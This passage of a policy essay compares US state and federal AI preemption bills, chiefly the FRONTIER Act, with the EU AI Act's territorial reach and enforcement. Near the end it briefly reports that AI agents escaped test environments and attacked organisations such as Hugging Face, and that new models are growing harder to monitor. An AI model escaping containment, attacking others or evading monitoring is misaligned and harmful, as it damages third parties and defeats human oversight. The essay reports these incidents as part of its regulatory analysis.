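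The US Justice Department, which had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, joined the case, but its own complaint relied on equal protection. On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, but the suspension is not evidence that the act was unconstitutional. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) shows that xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly asked for a pause in the case because the legislature might replace the act. The governor signed a narrower replacement on May 14, before any court had ruled on the challenges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

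xAI did win a temporary block on Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, which a federal appeals court granted in October, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). But AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech claims in that suit. The company also challenged AB 2013, mainly over trade secrets and free speech. A district court refused to suspend that law, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

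A case in Florida could test a state's power over development more directly. In September the state's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so if the court granted the request in those terms, Florida would be controlling work in California whether or not the resulting models reached anyone in Florida.

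## Federal bills that separate developing AI from using it

Congress can displace state AI laws by statute, however courts interpret the dormant Commerce Clause, just as it barred states from setting emission standards for new cars. Since late 2025, the White House and several members of Congress have proposed preempting state laws on how companies develop AI while letting states regulate how people use it. Market-access rules are hard to classify as regulating either development or use, because their duties arise when a developer offers a model but often concern work it did months earlier.

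### The executive order and the White House framework

President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on AI in November 2025, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. He signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order required the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify such laws and refer them to the task force, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

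The order could not cancel a state law. The administration can sue, but a judge would still have to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress had passed no general AI statute. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that month that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's review had stalled by about May. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement treating laws like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC replied that the commission can't preempt state law either.

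The administration had more success in Utah, where it only had to persuade legislators. In February 2026, a White House office told the state Senate's majority leader that HB 286, a frontier safety bill with the same computing threshold as SB 53, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

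In March the White House sent Congress a four-page framework proposing limits on state authority over AI. The White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* shows that the framework would also restrict state rules on using AI. States could not unduly burden lawful uses of AI, or penalise developers when other people break the law with their models. They could still enforce general child-protection laws.

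The claim that AI development is "inherently interstate" is a poor reason for treating it differently from use, since a training run takes place in particular buildings, whereas a chatbot can serve all fifty states at once. National security is a stronger reason, because a model built in one state could harm people in every other, and state governments don't negotiate with China. But that supports having federal rules on development, rather than having none. The administration seems partly persuaded by this argument. In May, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, officials were considering government clearance before the release of certain frontier models, according to National Law Review.

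### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have preempted state laws on how companies build AI models. The freeze would have lasted three years unless Congress extended it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the freeze as covering what a developer does before deployment. States would have kept their rules on how people use AI, along with general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws.

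The draft also proposed federal duties to replace the state ones, including transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) because it preempted so much state law. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court.

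The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills and narrowed the preemption. The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids states to adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosures about catastrophic risk
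- outside audits and verification
- reports of safety incidents

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt, because California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes nothing new. But Section 9 bans enforcement as well as adoption, and the summary would help a company argue that the bill covers SB 53.

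The June draft limited preemption to three years, but H.R. 9925 dropped that limit, so its preemption would last until Congress changed the law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, as objecting that "three years is a lifetime in AI". She attributes the three-year provision to the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June draft. Fiefia's objection applies with more force to H.R. 9925, though that bill covers fewer subjects.

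### Sorting AB 2013 and SB 53

SB 53's transparency report shows how hard it is to separate development from use. A developer must publish the report when it deploys a model, but a large developer's report mostly describes risk assessments from before the release. The requirement therefore also regulates the developer's earlier work, at least indirectly.

H.R. 9925 groups releasing a model with developing it. The bill lets states regulate how deployers and users deploy or use AI, but only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". Whether a state rule is allowed depends on who has the duty and what the duty concerns. The bill would therefore block a state rule on catastrophic risk whether the rule governed market access or development.

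The June draft would have gone further. Trahan's office said its preemption would reach AB 2013, California's law on training-data disclosure, and parts of SB 942, the state's law on watermarking AI content. AB 2013's duty arises when a system becomes available to Californians, so her office must have focused on the subject of the disclosure, which is the data the developer used before deployment. This reading has some merit, because a company that kept no records during training would struggle to publish the documents later. But by the same reasoning, a law requiring ingredient labels regulates cooking, and California's exhaust limits regulate engine design in Bavaria. States would lose most of their power over developers' products, even those sold to their own residents.

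AB 2013 would probably survive H.R. 9925. The federal bill preempts disclosure requirements about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk, and AB 2013 covers matters such as copyright and personal information.

Applied to the main duties in SB 53, the line between development and use gives different answers from H.R. 9925 as introduced:

| State duty | Development or use? | Effect of H.R. 9925 |
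|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Mostly development, though it covers decisions to deploy | Falls |
| Follow that framework | Both | Unclear |
| Publish a transparency report | Release is the trigger; much of the content is earlier testing | Falls |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Use, by the developer's own staff | Falls |
| Report safety incidents | Either, depending on when the incident happens | Falls |
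| Protect whistleblowers | Neither; it concerns employment | Probably survives |

It is unclear whether the duty to follow a framework would survive. Following a safety plan is different from disclosing it, auditing it or reporting an incident, but a court might decide that the duty is too closely tied to disclosure to survive on its own. H.R. 9925 has no whistleblower section, and none of its three areas obviously covers SB 53's whistleblower section.

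States would also keep some power over companies that only host other people's models, because the bill's definition of a developer excludes a company that is "solely a deployer". Illinois could therefore regulate a Chicago company that sells access to a Chinese open-weight model. A rule that allowed hosting only if the Chinese developer had published a safety framework would be harder to defend, because it might count as an obligation on the developer.

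### Developers based abroad

H.R. 9925 defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or started to train a frontier model, regardless of where it has its headquarters or trains its models. Large developers would have to register their principal place of business and, separately, each office in the United States, which suggests that the drafters expected some to be foreign.

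In American law, foreign commerce normally means trade between the United States and another country, so Larch, the hypothetical Canadian developer, would not be in foreign commerce merely by selling to Brazilians. Buying chips from an American company might put it in foreign commerce, but the bill also requires that someone make the model available or use it in interstate or foreign commerce. Larch would clearly have duties once it offered its Norwegian-trained model to New Yorkers.

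The bill is less certain to cover internal use abroad. Courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States, and in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome the presumption. A judge would probably apply the bill to a model that Larch offers to Americans, but might not apply it to a successor that only Larch's staff in Canada use. If Congress wants summaries of the risks from that successor, it should say so expressly in the bill.

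Read literally, the definition of a frontier model excludes even a domestic model that is still in training, because nobody has yet used or offered it. That reading would defeat the bill's provisions on development, so a court would probably reject it.

The spending thresholds could favour foreign companies. H.R. 9925 has three tiers of developer, and counts revenue and spending over the previous three years, including those of affiliates:

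| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, summaries of internal-use risks |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

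The bill counts spending only if a company paid or incurred it "in interstate or foreign commerce". Most of Google's spending would qualify. Alibaba could argue that its spending on salaries in Hangzhou and electricity from Chinese power stations would not, so it might spend as much as an American rival and still have fewer duties. The drafters may have added the phrase only to show that Congress had the power to regulate, but a foreign company's lawyers could still use it to make this argument.

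The computing threshold is the same 10^26 operations that the states use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise it but not lower it. If DeepSeek or another developer learned to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to lower the threshold.

### A national law's leverage

A federal rule would be harder to avoid than a Californian one, because a developer would have to give up the whole American market instead of just blocking Californians. A developer that hopes to compete with OpenAI or Google for American business would lose a lot by doing that.

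The federal government can also bring a foreign company to court more easily than a state can. In the *Nicastro* case, New Jersey's courts lacked jurisdiction over an English manufacturer because it had too little contact with the state. For claims under federal law, federal courts can count a foreign company's contacts with the country as a whole if no single state's courts have jurisdiction over it. The dormant Commerce Clause also limits only the states, not Congress.

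H.R. 9925 would impose much larger penalties than SB 53 does. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so one that continued for a year could cost up to $365 million. The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

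These orders can be limited to particular users or channels. The secretary could order a developer in Hangzhou to stop serving Americans without trying to control what it does in China. An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer, which might include an American hosting company. The order would be much harder to enforce against people already running a downloaded copy at home. A fine would also be difficult to collect from a company with no money in the United States.

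The Commerce Department has further leverage over Chinese developers because it licenses exports of advanced chips. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, though Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then. States can't grant or withhold these licences. H.R. 9925 doesn't make the licences conditional on safety duties, and it might even limit the department's ability to do so. Under the bill, a federal official could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. Refusing Alibaba chips because of such a risk could therefore be unlawful, though the department could still refuse them on ordinary military grounds.

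### One standard or state authority

Supporters of a single standard argue that fifty sets of rules waste effort and slow American companies. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute worries that a patchwork of state laws could harm the country's "global competitiveness", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them. Matt Schruers, its president, says conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses and could lead some services to withdraw from a state. He cites laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it.

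That conflict is real, but the FRONTIER Act wouldn't resolve it, because the bill leaves state rules protecting minors in place. Small businesses also don't train models with 10^26 operations. The case for one standard is stronger for AI laws in general than for the three frontier laws, which apply to few companies and are largely compatible.

Competition with China is a poor argument for preemption unless Congress also passes federal rules. State market-access rules cover Chinese developers that serve Americans, at least above the thresholds. If Congress preempted these rules without replacing them, it would free DeepSeek as well as OpenAI from them. A federal law with its own duties, such as H.R. 9925, avoids this problem and would give Washington more leverage over foreign companies than the states have.

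Fiefia defends state authority by arguing that states stepped in because Congress didn't act, and that they can test approaches for Congress to build on. H.R. 9925 is good evidence for his view. Its definitions closely follow California's SB 53, and its audit and registration rules resemble those of Illinois. The sponsors also improved on SB 53, for instance by requiring developers to report the theft of a model's weights whether or not anyone gets hurt. If Congress had frozen state laws in early 2025, the bill's drafters would have had much less to draw on.

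The best reply is that Congress can learn from state laws even if states don't keep them forever. A catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border, and one large state could in practice set rules for companies that also serve people in other states, who have no vote for its legislators. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while states kept control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Butler is close to a compromise, since he wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts set aside state rules that directly conflict with federal law.

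### Floor preemption after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would displace weaker state laws but let more protective ones stand. The revised bill would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

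A federal floor would make the distinction between development and use less important, because a state could regulate development if its rules were stricter. It would also give foreign developers the same national minimum as American ones. But someone would have to decide which rules are more protective. Deadlines are easy to compare, and the 72 hours for reporting an incident in H.R. 9925 would presumably replace California's 15 days. It is harder to rank a state audit that checks whether a company kept its promises against a federal assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate.

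H.R. 9925 will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In that case, Trahan would have to introduce her version again. Blair Levin, a former Federal Communications Commission official, predicted in October that Democrats would refuse to pass broad preemption and that Trump was unlikely to sign a bill that left state laws standing. If Trump vetoed such a bill, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant, thought preemption limited to safety testing might still be possible. He also expected that losing the Senate could push Republicans towards tougher bills such as the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026).

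## The EU AI Act

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is still debating. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages across all 27 member states. Unlike SB 1047 and SB 53, it specifies which connection with the market makes a foreign developer subject to it.

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A system is a product built on one or more models, as ChatGPT is built on OpenAI's. The rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, matter most for the handicap objection because they apply to the companies competing for the lead.

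### Placing a model on the Union market

Article 2 covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the Union market, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country", according to the text on ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. A provider is anyone who develops a model or has one developed and markets it under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge", according to SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*. Placing on the market means "the first making available" of a model or system on the Union market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. Guidelines published in July 2025 by the European Commission, the EU's executive, count downloads, apps and paid access over the internet as ways of placing a model on the market.

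If Larch, the hypothetical Canadian developer, sells only in Brazil, it has no duties under the Act's rules on models. It becomes a provider on the day it opens subscriptions to people in Lisbon, wherever its head office and chips are. A French company that trained a model in Paris and sold it only in Brazil wouldn't be placing it on the Union market either. New York's RAISE Act would cover a model developed in New York and sold only in Brazil, so the EU's rule is based more purely on market access.

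AI systems, but not models, have a second territorial link. According to the law firm White & Case (2024), a provider also comes under the Act if its system's output is used in the EU. Suppose Larch runs a recruitment system in Canada and sends a Portuguese employer only a ranked list of applicants. Larch comes under the Act because the employer uses the list in Portugal, even though Larch hasn't supplied the system to anyone there. Without this link, European companies could avoid the Act by sending the work to a contractor abroad.

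It is unclear how far the output rule extends. Article 2 refers to output used in the Union, while one of the Act's recitals and a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird refer to output intended for use there. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties. Under Article 2's broader wording, Larch might have duties merely because a Canadian client forwarded a report to Lisbon.

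### Research, testing and internal use

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A separate clause exempts models and systems developed solely for scientific research. A developer can therefore train and test a commercial model without first satisfying the Act. The exemption doesn't excuse the developer from documenting or evaluating the model once it is offered to Europeans.

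The Act sets one early deadline for providers, who must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission expects companies to estimate the computation before a large training run. OpenAI, which already serves Europeans, would have trouble ignoring the deadline, but Larch could reasonably argue that it isn't a provider until its first European release.

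It is harder to tell whether the Act covers internal use. A recital says the duties on models don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But Article 2 covers providers that place models on the market, and a model that only Larch's staff use in Canada would seem to fall outside it. SB 53 expressly requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but it is less clear than the Act about which foreign companies must provide them.

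### Duties on models

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training used fewer operations.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that an open licence removes some of the documentation duties but none of those for systemic risk. The main duties divide like this:

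| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

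A model counts as open-source only if its weights are public and its licence lets people use, change and redistribute it freely, so publishing the weights under a restrictive licence is not enough.

The Act's computing threshold is lower than SB 53's, so Chinese developers are much closer to reaching it. By the estimates given earlier, DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of 10^25 operations and Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model about half. A successor trained with three times as much computing as V3 would be roughly at the threshold. The Commission still depends heavily on what companies declare. In an open letter in November 2026, three advocacy groups asked EU leaders to build the EU's own capacity to check claims about computing and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

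### The authorised representative

A model provider based outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. If the provider breaks its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why.

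The representative requirement gives the EU a person within reach of its own courts who holds the paperwork, which New York and Illinois lack. The exception for open-source models weakens this requirement. DeepSeek released V3 under an open licence and, by the estimate above, the model falls below the threshold, so DeepSeek would not need a representative for it. DeepSeek would still have to provide a copyright policy and a training summary, though the Act gives providers of models released before August 2, 2025 until August 2, 2027 to comply.

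The Act also does not make somebody else responsible for a foreign developer's model in the way that product law often does. The law firm Freshfields points out that the roles of importer and distributor exist only for AI systems. A company in Frankfurt that only rents out access to a Chinese model is therefore not its importer. If the company builds a chatbot on the model and sells it under its own name, it becomes the provider of that system and has duties for the chatbot.

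### Copyright in training done abroad

EU copyright law generally lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right. The Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with that law, including a way to recognise such reservations.

Copyright is territorial. If a developer copies a French newspaper's archive onto a server in Texas, American law normally governs the copying. In 2025, during a lawsuit in London, Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by training an image model, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

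Recital 106 of the AI Act is meant to close that gap. It states that every provider that places a model on the Union market should meet the copyright duty, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying happened. The stated reason is that nobody should gain an advantage in the European market by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. California's legislature gave much the same reason when it extended its cage rules to eggs from other states.

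It is doubtful that the recital succeeds. The binding article requires providers to have a policy to comply with Union copyright law, and a provider could reply that this law does not govern a server in Texas. The Commission has the better argument about purpose, because a duty confined to training inside the Union would leave out most of the models that Europeans use. Even on the Commission's reading, the duty alone would not entitle the newspaper to damages for the copying in Texas.

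### Who signed the code of practice

Independent experts drafted a code of practice for model providers, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and a third chapter, on safety and security, applies to those whose models have systemic risk.

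The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, Arab 48 reports. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese company was on the list the Commission published in August 2025.

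Providers that refuse to sign the code still have all their duties under the Act. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. His firm represents model providers, so he has seen the requests they receive, but he also has an interest in companies taking those requests seriously.

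The code matters for external testing because it contains the detailed requirement for independent evaluators, with some exceptions. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's article on systemic risk requires evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave, but doesn't specify who must carry them out. A Chinese developer that never signed the code could argue that its own tests are enough, and the Commission would have to show why they aren't.

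### The Brussels effect, forecast and outcome

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tried to predict which parts of the proposed Act would spread. They distinguished two routes. In a de facto effect, companies also offer their EU-compliant product in other countries because a second version isn't worth the trouble. In a de jure effect, other governments copy the rules.

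They worked from Bradford's conditions and added detail about the cost of separate versions. That cost is high when a requirement forces "early forking", where a developer must change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two products in parallel. It is low when the developer can add or remove a feature at the end. Demand also matters, because if compliance made a product so expensive or limited that Europeans stopped buying it, a multinational would have less reason to stay in Europe and more reason to sell a different version elsewhere.

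Their main prediction was about high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine or recruitment, which they estimated made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They expected a de facto effect for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and some legal software, particularly from requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. They thought an effect was less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. They saw only a modest chance of one for labels on AI-generated content, which companies might keep outside Europe if removing them came to look dishonest.

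Nobody can test the main prediction yet. The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so companies have had little reason to design their products to comply.

The proposal that Siegmann and Anderljung studied had no specific rules for general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. They noted that lawmakers might add some, and that developers might make these models comply everywhere so that products built on them would satisfy European law by default. Lawmakers did add such rules, which now offer the best evidence on whether the Act affects models outside Europe.

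The evidence for a Brussels effect is mixed. No developer appears to train a separate frontier model for Europe, so a safeguard built into a model's weights protects users in Jakarta as well as Berlin, and users in both cities can read a published safety framework. But 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks, more than a year before the Act's duties on models applied. The EU has turned some of these promises into legal duties, which makes them harder to abandon, but it did not originate them. OpenAI's request that California accept a signature on the European code is better evidence of a Brussels effect, because it shows a company trying to reuse its European compliance work elsewhere.

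Other practices stay in Europe because they involve reporting to the regulator. Signatories of the code send the AI Office a confidential report on a model's risks around the time of its release. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, or within two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Americans receive neither report. Under European data protection law, which predates the AI Act, Meta also lets Europeans object to the use of their public posts for training, an option it has not given Americans.

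The de jure forecast has partly held up. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, regulates "high-impact" systems and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Colorado's 2024 act also borrowed the idea of high-risk systems, but the state replaced the act with a narrower law before it took effect. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to copy the EU, and suggested in passing that Californian rules might shape federal ones. The FRONTIER Act, which takes its definitions from California's SB 53, is close to what they suggested.

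*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the New York Times was describing the AI Act as a "cautionary tale" because of its slow and underfunded enforcement. A law can still spread under those conditions, but companies have less reason to redesign a product if they don't expect the regulator to act.

### Products that companies withheld from Europe

Apple and Meta are the usual examples of companies that keep AI products out of Europe, and Andreessen Horowitz used both against SB 1047. Neither company blamed the AI Act for the delays in 2024:

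| Product | Announcement | Law or reason the company gave | Later history in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | June 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Arrived around the end of March 2025 |
| Meta AI assistant | June 2024 | Data protection | Arrived in March 2025, with text chat only |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | July 2024 | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment | Licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded the EU |

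Apple delayed AI features for iPhones in Europe, saying that the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, might force it to open its devices to rivals in ways that endangered users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, thought the delay showed that Apple was using AI to disable competition. American iPhone users got the features in October 2024 and Europeans about five months later. In 2025 Apple blamed the same law for a delay in bringing live translation through its earphones to Europe, where the feature arrived at the end of that year.

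Meta paused its assistant after Ireland's data protection authority asked it to hold off training on Europeans' posts. The company said it could offer only a second-rate product without them, but it then launched the assistant with a model it had not trained on those posts. Data protection law meant that Europeans got the assistant several months late and without some features, but it affected the product less than Meta had suggested.

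The image models are the only real withdrawal in the table. Meta told journalists that it was holding them back because of the regulatory environment, and its main concern was again data protection. Since it published the weights, it could only exclude Europeans through the licence, which denied rights to people living in the EU and companies with their main office there, but anyone could still copy the files. The Commission's guidelines partly address this. If the developer has clearly excluded the European market and another company builds the model into a product for that market, that company becomes the model's provider. It then takes on the provider's duties, even though it may know very little about how the model was made.

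More recently, the US government tightly limited the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos outside the United States, and the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could test the model, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. A European official expected this to happen again. When a developer's home government controls its exports, the EU can set conditions for a model's release in Europe but can't obtain the model.

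No developer appears to have withdrawn a frontier model from the EU because of the AI Act's duties on models. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking those duties only since August 2026, so developers have had little time to decide that leaving would be cheaper.

### The amendments of 2026

Shortly before those powers began, the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new dates. Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028. Providers of generative systems already on the market now have until December 2, 2026 to mark their output in machine-readable form.

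The postponement applied to foreign and European companies alike. A Hangzhou company that wants to sell recruitment software in Milan, for example, gained the same extra time as a Munich competitor. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate sexual images, video or audio of people without their consent, and the ban took effect at the start of December, as Sky TG24's *Deepfake, scatta la stretta Ue* (2026) reports. Minnesota's attempt to ban similar tools is on hold because xAI raised free-speech objections under the US Constitution. The EU also protects free expression, but neither those protections nor the Act exempts a system because its developer is American.

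### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that it can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Alibaba reported revenue of about $137 billion for the financial year that ended in March 2025, so its maximum fine based on that year would be about $4.1 billion if the Commission counted the whole group. California can seek at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

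The first requests for information went out that month. Mätzler dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One group of companies had to explain how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The other companies, which had neither published detailed training summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, had to account for the summaries and their copyright policies.

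Virkkunen said about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq puts the second group at more than 30 companies, but that seems to be the approximate total for both groups. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

The inclusion of Chinese companies is direct evidence against the second premise of the handicap objection, that rules leave foreign rivals alone. The evidence is limited because a request for information is a small burden on a company and the Commission has not named the Chinese recipients. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that Virkkunen later said all the companies asked about safety had replied. But she did not say which set of questions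 the Chinese companies received, so her statement doesn't establish that any of them answered.

On November 6 the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, agents running on their models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that it had learned of some from the press and lacked a full picture. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

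Some newspapers called this an investigation. According to ECO, Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and said a formal investigation could follow.

The attacks exposed a weakness in a law that depends on models being placed on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, complained in September that the Act excludes research and testing and so leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, disagreed, telling AFP that the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for instance through a cyberattack. A Commission official put the position more narrowly in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Act does not apply during testing but starts to apply once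 a model escapes and affects the European market.

The members of parliament have the better reading of the text, at least for a model that no European could yet use. If such a model escaped and attacked a company in Paris, it would have an effect in the Union, but its developer would not have supplied it to anyone there for distribution or use. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that refers to planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and an escape is hardly that. The Commission's case is much stronger if the model was already on sale in Europe, because the exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. Its case is also stronger against a company that has signed the code, which asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life. A developer with no European customers would therefore have the best defence, even if its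 agents did the same damage.

The AI Office's small staff also limits enforcement. Its safety unit had only about 40 people in September, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was not at the level he would like. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, but a full evaluation of one frontier model would still occupy much of its staff.

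The Commission also has to consider how the US government would react to a large fine on an American company. The United States has repeatedly attacked the EU's digital rules, and the European official who spoke to AFP admitted that dependence on American technology makes enforcement harder. That official, like Benifei and Virkkunen, wants Europe to build more of its own technology. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider under the Act or ordered a model off the European market.

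## China's rules for AI services offered to its public

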